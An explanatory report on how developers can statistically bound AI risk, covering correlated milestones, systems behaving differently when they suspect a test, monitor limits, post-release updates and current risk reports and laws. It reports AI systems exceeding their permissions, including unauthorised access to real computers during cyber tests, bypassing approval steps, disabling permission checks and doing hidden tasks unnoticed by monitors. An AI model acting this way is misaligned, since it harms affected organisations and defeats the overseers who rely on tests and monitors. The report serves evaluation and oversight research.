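Independence matters even more when a certificate combines results from separate steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* studies dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent setting up its own infrastructure, that require passing several milestones in order. Evaluators want to know how likely the agent is to complete the task in deployment if it can make many attempts. Complete successes are rare, so they prepare a starting state at each milestone and run the agent from there.

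The main example comes from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The 97.5% upper bound on the chance of passing all four milestones is the largest product of the four success probabilities for which forty failures in a row would still have at least a 2.5% chance. That product is largest when the four probabilities are equal. Solving (1−p)^40 = 0.025 gives *p* = 8.8%, so the bound is about 0.006%.

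If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four consecutive successes to finish the task. Within *B* attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone, such a run can end in *B*−3 places. Adding up the probabilities gives a completion risk of at most (*B*−3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent instead keeps all its progress, any four successes are enough, and the largest risk consistent with the record is 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven.

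| What a failure erases | Attempts with a completion risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | 20 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The middle row follows from the paper's general formula, which counts the possible endings of two separate runs of two successes. A computer-assisted proof extends the first row to 185 attempts. If a developer wrongly assumed that failures erase all progress, the certificate for 169 attempts would be worthless, because an agent that kept its progress could have a completion risk above 99.9%. The gap widens with more attempts. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 failed runs if failures erase progress and 16 million if they don't.

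These figures also assume that the deployed agent does not skip milestones or find another route, and that, after any history of earlier attempts, its chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the chance measured in the evaluation. The paper has not tested this transport assumption. It could fail if the agent reaches a milestone in a more favourable state than the evaluators prepared, or learns from its failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites earlier work showing that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

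It also matters that the limit holds after every history, not just on average. Suppose a hidden cause, such as a leaked password, is present in a share *r* of deployments, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. An evaluator who starts each run in a fresh environment sees a success rate of *r* at both milestones of a two-step task. The agent completes the task in two attempts with probability *r*, rather than the *r*² that independent attempts would give, because the cause that gets it past the first milestone also gets it past the second.

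With four milestones, the error is far greater. The forty failures are consistent with an *r* of 8.8%, so the risk of completing the task in just four attempts could be 8.8% instead of the 0.006% calculated by assuming independence. Correlation between milestones raises the risk itself, whereas correlation between test episodes reduces the information in the sample. More runs from fresh environments can only narrow the estimate of *r*. To detect a shared cause, evaluators would have to let some successful runs continue to the next milestone, which they cannot do when no run has succeeded.

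### Outcomes with unknown dependence

Calculating the design effect requires an estimate of the correlation between outcomes, but a developer may not know which outcomes depend on each other. Epstein, Kaido and Seo (2016) construct confidence regions for this situation in *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models*. They study economic theories that narrow the outcome of each experiment to a set of possibilities without explaining which one occurs. For example, a theory may predict that either of two outcomes can arise in a market, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Economists who do not explain how the outcome is selected usually still assume that sample frequencies converge. Epstein and colleagues object that someone who does not understand the selection has no basis for this assumption.

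An AI agent's episodes could have the same structure. In some episodes harm is unavoidable and in some it is impossible. In the rest it depends on something the developer has not modelled, such as how a website responds that day. Let θ₁ be the probability that harm is unavoidable and θ₂ the probability that it is at least possible. In any sample, the share of harmful episodes lies between the share where harm was unavoidable and the share where it was possible. This is true even if the unmodelled factor changes from day to day or affects thousands of episodes at once. If the kinds of episode are independent draws, the usual normal approximation applies to these two shares. With an observed harm rate of *f*, the region contains every pair that satisfies

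θ₁ − c√(θ₁(1−θ₁)/n) ≤ f ≤ θ₂ + c√(θ₂(1−θ₂)/n).

At the 95% level, *c* is 1.645 if θ₁ is 0 or θ₂ is 1, because only the other inequality then matters. When both inequalities matter, *c* is between 1.955 and 1.96.

In simulations, large groups of experiments shared the same unmodelled selection. Two standard methods with nominal 95% coverage had actual coverage of about 92%, even with 65,536 observations, while the robust region had 97%. The robust region was slightly larger than the others in small samples and nearly the same size in large ones.

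However, the region sets no upper limit on θ₂, which is a serious limitation for a safety certificate. With 38 harmful episodes in 1,900, it excludes only values below about 1.5%, because harm might have been possible in every episode but not have happened in most of them. The developer therefore needs a separate argument that few outcomes depend on unmodelled factors. If the developer can show that outcomes depend on such factors in at most 1% of the tested part, θ₂ is at most 3.7%, and the upper bound on the overall risk is 8.5%.

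The region covers the true pair (θ₁, θ₂), not an identified set. Epstein and colleagues argue that the usual identified set makes little sense here because it consists of the parameter values that fit the long-run frequencies, and those frequencies may not exist. A developer who tested forever might never see the harm rate settle.

They still assume finitely many possible outcomes and that the theory lists the right ones for each kind of episode. The kinds of episode must be independent or depend on each other in a known way, so prompts from shared templates still need a correction. θ₁ and θ₂ must also be the same in every experiment. If the developer updates the system during testing, the region may describe neither version.

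## What can be certified when the system behaves differently under test or changes afterwards?

Correlated test cases make a confidence region too narrow, and a developer who knows the correlation can widen it. A wider margin for sampling error doesn't help when a system behaves differently under test, because the test results come from a different distribution than the system's behavior in deployment, so the region is built around the wrong quantity.

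The harm rate of reachable episodes is μ_T under test, and the harm rate of the same kinds of episode in deployment is μ_D. The evaluation data identify only μ_T. If μ_T is 2%, as in the running example, but μ_D is 10%, the set and point regions still cover the interval from 1.9% to 6.9% at their stated confidence level. But the true risk lies between 9.5% and 14.5%, so both regions almost always miss it. Neither more tests nor reweighting can correct this, because the inputs are the same in both settings and only the outcomes differ.

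### How often systems suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable systems. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the system considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for unintended goals or conduct.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. An investigator with access to the system's internal activations reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that the activations link awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. The shares for three earlier Claude systems were between 32% and 36%.

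The result also depends on how awareness of being tested is measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 compares probes that read activations, a tool that translates activations into sentences, and a follow-up question asking the system how likely it is that the transcript was a test. The three measures correlate only weakly. On audit scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probe scores were comparable to those for genuine internal use, while the other two measures showed markedly more awareness. A developer who relied on the probes alone would have concluded that the system took these scenarios for real use.

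Some scenarios may be impossible to disguise. All the measures were higher for inherently suspicious scenarios, such as a request to buy nuclear material. Such tests are still informative if real events of that kind arouse the same suspicion, but Anthropic could not check this because it lacks a reliable source of comparable high-stakes deployment transcripts.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

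A system can suspect it is being tested and still act exactly as it would otherwise. A certificate depends on the difference between μ_D and μ_T, which none of these rates measures. The 43% comes closest because it counts transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice, but it does not show whether the choice became safer or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either for Mythos 5.2.

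Researchers can measure how test awareness affects a system's behavior by suppressing that awareness and seeing what changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5 in 200 audit scenarios, chosen to include many where the system tended to mention being tested. While the system ran, the researchers weakened one of three activation patterns associated with test awareness. As controls, they weakened five patterns derived from arbitrary pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving.

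Only one of the three patterns had a clear effect. Weakening this pattern, which came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, made the system mention tests less and misbehave more. The largest increases were in accepting authorisation the system could not verify and in bypassing approval steps, while help with weapons stayed near zero. The system often noted a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. But some controls increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the system in any way.

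This is fair evidence that suspicion of being tested improves behaviour somewhat in these scenarios, but a developer cannot use it in a certificate. The results are average scores on an audit scale, not harm rates. The scenarios were also still tests, and weakening one activation pattern does not make a test equivalent to deployment.

A difference can also have causes other than suspicion. In coding tasks, Mythos 5 had picked up habits of presentation that graders rewarded during training, such as declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, these habits became less common, although awareness of a grader fell only modestly. Proving that a system never suspected a test would therefore not prove that μ_D equals μ_T.

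### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude systems gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The systems ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released versions. These runs were designed as tests but had real consequences, as deployment can, so the split between μ_T and μ_D does not fit them well.

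In these incidents, the belief that nothing was real may have made behaviour worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a system behaves better when it suspects a test. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said in its reasoning that real systems were simulated, and carried on. If that pattern were general, μ_T would be higher than μ_D and tests would overstate the risk.

Anthropic examined this by rerunning Mythos 5 from two points in the transcript with edited evidence. At the later point, stronger but still ambiguous signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations acknowledging that possibility from about 11% to 88%. The share that acted outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the test, stayed at about 45%. When the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, the system never continued by its original route,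 although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations. An experiment with only the ambiguous signs would have shown almost no difference in behaviour between test and reality, so the measured difference depends heavily on which signs researchers vary.

Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer systems, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer systems acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer systems behave better because of improved training or because they recognise evaluations. Either could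 produce the same test results, but the second would leave much more risk in deployment.

A separate incident involved Mythos 5 in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the system took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that rate is about 10% to 36%. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs that could have obtained internet access. The reviews covered different systems and exercises, and neither gives a harm rate for a released product. AISI has since tightened internet access and added live monitoring (2026), so its figure does not describe its current tests either.

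The incidents also show that a developer can be more confident in its tests than they justify. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "fairly confident" it could test Mythos 5 for major alignment issues. In September, it acknowledged that its pre-release audit had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It now calls representative alignment tests an open research problem.

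### An allowance for different behaviour

Suppose a developer can defend a limit *d* on how much higher the harm rate is in deployment than under test, so that μ_D ≤ μ_T + d. Substituting this into the basic bound gives

R ≤ p(μ_T + d) + (1−p).

The upper bound on the tested part rises by *d*, and the bound on the overall risk rises by *pd*. The table applies this to the 38 harmful episodes in 1,900 and accounts for sampling error.

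| Allowance d | 95% upper bound, tested part | 95% upper bound, overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 point | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| 5 points | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| 20 points | 22.5% | 26.4% |
| No defensible limit | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, every reachable episode could be harmful in deployment however well the system did in the tests, so the only valid upper bound on the risk is 1. The lower bound is likewise 0, so set coverage and point coverage give the same uninformative interval, [0, 1].

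If *d* is known, both kinds of coverage still hold, because the developer only widens the region by a constant at each end. If the developer estimates *d* from an experiment, that estimate can be wrong too. Using 97.5% upper limits for both *d* and μ_T keeps the combined bound at the 95% level.

Measuring how often the system suspects a test can set a ceiling on *d*. Suppose the system suspects a test in a share *s* of test episodes and behaves in all the others as it would in deployment. Only the outcomes in the episodes where it suspects a test could then change, so *d* is at most *s*. If Anthropic's 43% applied to the running example and the measurement caught every case of suspicion, the upper bound would be about 48%. At AISI's 96%, it would be almost 99%. The true difference may be close to zero, but a developer needs other evidence to show that.

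Evaluators could also count only the episodes in which the system did not suspect a test. If it suspected one in 96% of 1,900 episodes, 76 would remain. No failures in those 76 would give an upper bound of 3.9%, compared with 0.16% for no failures in all 1,900. This only works if the remaining episodes are typical, and they probably would not be, because the scenarios that evaluators care about most tend to look most like tests.

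A better method is a randomised experiment in which the developer runs the same tasks in two environments, one with known signs of testing and one without, and compares the harm rates. With 1,900 episodes in each and a harm rate of 2% in both, the 95% upper limit on the difference is 0.75 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 0.1 points would take about 106,000 episodes in each environment. But the environment without known signs is still a test, and the system may react to signs that nobody has noticed. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments to reduce this problem. It makes a small *d* more plausible but cannot prove it.

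### What live sampling can restore

A random sample of live episodes measures μ_D directly. For the traffic it covers, *p* is 1 and *d* is 0. The system may still treat some live episodes as tests, but that is part of its deployment behaviour, so the sample includes the effects. If 3,000 independent live episodes contain no harm, the harm rate over that period is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the developer needs no assumption about how the system behaves in tests.

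This evidence comes too late for a certificate required before release. A developer can limit exposure by first releasing the system to a small random share of users, but those users bear the risk that the certificate was supposed to rule out. If the harm is irreversible, exposing even a small group may be unacceptable.

Live sampling also depends on recognising harm. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in internal use, monitoring caught the system working around safety controls or disabling permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the monitor detects only a fifth of such cases, the true share could be up to 0.05%. The missed cases may also be the ones that matter most. When Anthropic replayed its cybersecurity incidents, new monitors that read a system's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify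 the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

As with graders, a monitor calibrated on one release may detect less on the next than the calibration suggests. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from pre-deployment tests of recent systems that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

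### Changes after the evaluation

A certificate bounds R(a, θ) for one configuration, and configurations change quickly. Anthropic published a system card dated June 9, 2026 for Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5. By June 11 it had changed how one of Fable 5's new safeguards behaved and updated the card. The outside evaluator METR (2026) published observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day of its release, but had made them on September 23 using an early snapshot. A single release can also contain several configurations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model with different safeguards, so each would need its own bound.

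If an update can change the outcome in at most a share *u* of episodes, it raises the risk by at most *u*. For example, if a developer adds a safeguard that passes 1% of conversations to another system, the upper bound of 7.4% becomes 8.4% until new tests support a different bound.

A safeguard can be a reason to raise a risk bound, because safeguards can have side effects. Anthropic ran its audit on Fable 5.1 as released, with conversations that triggered a safeguard handed to older systems. Scores became slightly worse on several measures because the older systems were less well aligned, though they were also less able to give dangerous help. Retraining is harder to allow for because it can change the system's behaviour in every episode. *u* is then 100%, and the developer has to repeat the evaluation.

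New tools and new users add kinds of episode that were not part of the certified deployment. If these make up a share *v* of the new total and the old episodes are unaffected, a bound of *r* becomes

(1−v)r + v.

With *v* at 10%, the 7.4% bound rises to 16.7%. The assumption about old episodes may fail if the system starts using a new tool in tasks it used to do without one.

Small changes also accumulate. Twelve monthly updates, each affecting up to 0.5% of episodes, could add up to six percentage points to the harm rate in a year. A certificate should therefore state which version it covers and when it expires. Continued live sampling shows whether past updates raised the harm rate, but it cannot bound the effect of the next one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier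 systems a poor guide to later ones.

### Harms that may happen only once

A low harm rate per episode can still make a catastrophe likely over a whole deployment. If each of N independent episodes has a probability *q* of causing one, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1−q)^N.

To keep this below 1% over a million episodes, *q* has to be about one in 100 million. Certifying that with 95% confidence would take roughly 300 million independent tests without a failure, even if the system behaved identically in tests and deployment.

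A system could exploit this difference in scale by misbehaving very rarely. In tests, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action in 1% of cases. It took the action sometimes, but in less than 1% of cases, when the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for producing one. In the three settings without either, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. This suggests that the system could not carry out such a strategy unaided, but Anthropic points out that acting more rarely than intended would make the behaviour harder to detect. If a system misbehaved once in 10,000 episodes, a test of 4,000 episodes would miss it about two thirds of the time, while a million live episodes would include about a hundred cases.

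For some events, a rate per episode is not meaningful. All copies of a system share the same weights, so one flaw could affect every copy at once, and the whole deployment would then be a single trial. A developer could treat earlier releases as the trials instead, but ten releases without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the probability of a catastrophe in the next one. Even that bound holds only if the new release is a draw from the same process as the old ones, which is doubtful when each release is more capable than the last. Anthropic used an informal version of this argument for Mythos 5, reasoning that earlier systems had behaved in use broadly as its tests predicted and that a dramatic change between similar systems seemed unlikely. This can support a judgement about risk, but it does not provide an error probability.

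The developer can still certify the parts of a catastrophe that it can test repeatedly. If a safeguard stops all of 300 independent staged attempts at some dangerous action, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. If there will be at most one real attempt, and stopping it is no harder than stopping a staged one, the probability that it succeeds is also at most 1%. The developer doesn't have to estimate how likely the attempt is, because the calculation assumes it will happen. If there could be up to ten attempts, the bound on the probability that at least one succeeds is 10%, provided the system does not learn from being stopped.

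## What do current risk reports and laws ask developers to show?

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from its systems in words. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, put the risk from misalignment at "very low", though higher than for earlier systems. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August and kept it there for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. The November rating comes with no number or confidence level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but calls such category judgements "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then simply decides whether the system has crossed a threshold.

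### What "low" means

One of the eight claims supporting the August report's rating is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". A system that hid such misalignment in every test would produce the same results as a well-behaved one, so it belongs to the identified set. A worst-case claim would have to bound the harm from that system too. Anthropic says catastrophic harm from such a system is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which is much weaker than "low".

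Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means 2%, that "somewhat likely" means 60%, and that unmitigated misalignment of this kind always ends in catastrophe. This possibility then adds 2% × 40%, or 0.8%, to the overall risk, while the worst case over the identified set is at least 40%. Anthropic's rating is therefore about actual risk, but it isn't an actual-risk certificate either, because it averages over what the company finds plausible, and a certificate has to hold whichever deployment model is true.

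The rating also combines an estimate with a margin for doubt. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it moved the rating to "low" because the cybersecurity incidents had made Anthropic less certain, even though its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. A reader can't tell how large the margin is. The same card gives confidence intervals for capabilities. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98 on Anthropic's capability index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Anthropic obtained the interval by recalculating the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so it shows how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks, not how the system behaves in deployment.

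### Untested conditions and adjusted safeguards

Anthropic concluded in April, as quoted by Redwood Research, that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". It argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned system. This assumes that the assessment as a whole is sensitive enough. If it catches only half of such systems, a clean result at best halves the odds of misalignment. The August report lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-specific misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

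For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's reasoning is closer to worst-case planning. It finds it hard to establish whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. So it treats the system as if it could, and relies on safeguards to keep the risk "low, but still not negligible".

That argument covers only traffic that passes through the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the bioweapons classifiers were off for those chats over eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. The contractors were using a configuration without the classifiers, so a bound for the protected configuration would not have applied to them.

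A developer can at least state in advance which configurations a claim covers. Anthropic (2025) did this in its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 by setting conditions for extending the analysis to later systems. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards in response to tests. It trained its cybersecurity classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then repeatedly added attacks from its automated red team. This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but a certificate would need attacks that were not used in training. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) for the public version, Fable 5.1. Turning this into a bound would require knowing how many independent attempts testers made and how often similar attempts succeed against a safeguard known to be weak.

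Comparisons between releases can also involve a change of safeguards. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a system can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of cases with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview reached 15% in both settings, but against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its release. This is the right comparison for a risk R(a, θ), because the monitor is part of configuration *a*. But the figures measure what the system can do when told to hide a task, and how often it hides tasks in deployment is a separate unknown.

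### A threshold without an error probability

A numerical threshold doesn't settle how to treat uncertainty. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the systems in the August report was low, but found it plausible that those systems had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

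Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 stays below the threshold for automated research, and cites a METR estimate that AI speeds up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three times. If the rule compares the best estimate with a limit of two, Anthropic is just below the limit. If Anthropic had to show with 95% confidence that the speed-up was less than two, it would probably fail because the estimate is so uncertain. A threshold of two doesn't specify which rule applies, even though the two rules would probably lead to opposite decisions.

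### What the laws require

Anthropic uses one framework to comply with both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sorts systems into tiers by capability. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 system gives meaningful help with known attack techniques, while a Tier 2 system can run whole operations autonomously and develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and says it is getting closer to Tier 2. The framework does not assign a probability of harm to each tier, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires one.

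Companies that sign the EU code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a rating such as "moderate" is enough. Signatories also set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for the limits of their evaluations and safeguards. That margin serves the same purpose as widening a confidence region, but the code doesn't require a confidence level for it.

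SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a system will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and a framework that includes their own thresholds. The act sets no maximum probability and requires no statistical guarantee, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer who advertises a 95% guarantee that fails in 10% of evaluations might therefore have a legal problem.

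New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. A developer can meet all of these requirements without calculating an upper bound on risk.

Independent audits could still make certificates more credible, depending on what the auditor gets to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Reviewers with this access can check an argument for gaps, but they can't draw a new sample or find out how many configurations the developer tried. Even with more access, an auditor can't check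 an error probability that the developer never stated.

### A limit set by an authority

Levy and Perl surveyed the rules in the EU, China and the United States in April 2026 and found that no major framework specified a measurable level of acceptable risk. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to document risk management and robustness but does not specify what form the evidence must take. They propose that an authority publicly set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, to keep that value judgement separate from the developer's measurement.

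Their test for an image classifier works as follows:

- Draw a random sample of images from one category, such as pedestrians, and keep those that the system classifies correctly.
- Generate random variations of each image, with glare or sensor noise for instance, and record the system's confidence in its highest-ranked wrong answer.
- Fit a normal distribution to these confidence scores, and calculate the probability that the score crosses a failure threshold.
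- Average the probabilities over all the images and add a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality.

The system passes if the result is at most the authority's limit. Anyone can repeat the test and perhaps refute the certificate, which is an advantage over a rating of "low". The developer has to repeat the test after any material update. Since the certificate covers only conditions that the developer can sample, nothing in it is partially identified, and set and point coverage are the same.

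The weakest part is the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution. The limit in Levy and Perl's braking example is one failure in a billion, which corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the mean. A thousand variations of an image would rarely include one beyond four standard deviations, so the calculated probability depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. A goodness-of-fit test on the same thousand scores can't check the shape that far out.

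Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often fail the goodness-of-fit test when the variations are random typing errors, even after a transformation meant to make the scores normally distributed. The developer then has to narrow the certified range or check every possible input, which is rarely feasible. They add that the method can be accurate even when the test fails. In one exhaustive check, its robustness estimates were 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with true figures of 94.61% and 93.84%. This accuracy is enough for limits of a few per cent, but the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 1.7 million times the limit in the braking example.

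Hoeffding's inequality creates a different difficulty. Levy and Perl point out that it lets the developer calculate the required sample size in advance, and mention a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. Even if the estimated failure rate were zero, the sample would have to satisfy

√( log(100) / 2n ) ≤ 10⁻⁹,

which gives an *n* of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Simply counting passes and failures, with an exact binomial bound, would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The limit is also per hour of operation, while the test measures a failure rate per image variation, so the developer would have to convert one into the other.

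Several kinds of failure never enter the calculation. Because the test keeps only images that the system classifies correctly, it ignores mistakes on unaltered images. If the system misses 1% of pedestrians before anyone adds glare, and the certified failure rate is 0.1%, the overall rate could be about 1.1%. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, inputs outside the certified range and later changes in the environment. They add up the risk over a list of failure conditions, weighting each by how often it occurs:

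P_total ≈ Σ_i ω_i P(failure | condition i).

In the braking example, the conditions are glare, a damaged lens and sensor noise. The sum has no term for conditions missing from the list. In the basic bound, that term would be the untested share, 1−p. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects when the car has left the certified range and switches to a safe manoeuvre. This helps to the extent that the monitor detects unlisted conditions.

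A developer whose system fails the test may retrain it and apply again, so the authority would also have to divide the permitted error probability among the attempts. The test's performance in practice is still unknown, because the braking example is a worked illustration with no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl name a trial on a real deployed system as a priority.

### Wording a certificate

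A certificate can state exactly what it claims even if no law requires it to. The developer in the earlier example with two safeguards has data for a claim about either actual or worst-case risk. It traced 400 attacks, found that 180 came through files, and installed safeguard A, which stops attacks through web pages. It couldn't trace the attacks in another 5% of episodes. With a margin of 1.645 standard errors, its bound is 6.87%, which supports a claim about actual risk. A worst-case claim requires 1.96 standard errors, because the developer chose the safeguard using the same data, and this raises the bound to 6.90%. The actual-risk claim also holds only if attackers don't react to the developer's choice. The worst-case claim holds whichever channels the untraceable attacks use, but not if the traceable attacks switch channels. If those all moved to files, harm could reach the full 8.8%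 of episodes.

An actual-risk claim could read:

> We estimate that, with safeguard A, attacks cause harm in at most 6.87% of episodes. Our method gives a bound below the actual risk in at most 5% of repeated evaluations (point coverage). This result assumes that attacks remain at 8.8% of episodes, that our traced attacks are a random sample of the traceable ones, that safeguard A works as it did in tests, and that attackers do not react to our choice of safeguard. We could not test which channel attackers use in a further 5% of episodes, so the bound allows for any mix of channels there.

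A worst-case claim could read:

> With safeguard A, our upper bound on the share of episodes in which attacks cause harm is 6.90% under every deployment model that fits our evidence. Our method gives a bound below the worst case across those models in at most 5% of repeated evaluations, even though we chose the safeguard on the same data (set coverage). Both figures assume that attacks remain at 8.8% of episodes, our traced attacks are a random sample of the traceable ones, traceable attacks do not shift from web pages to files, and safeguard A works as it did in tests. We could not test which channel attackers use in a further 5% of episodes, and the bound treats all of those episodes as harmful.
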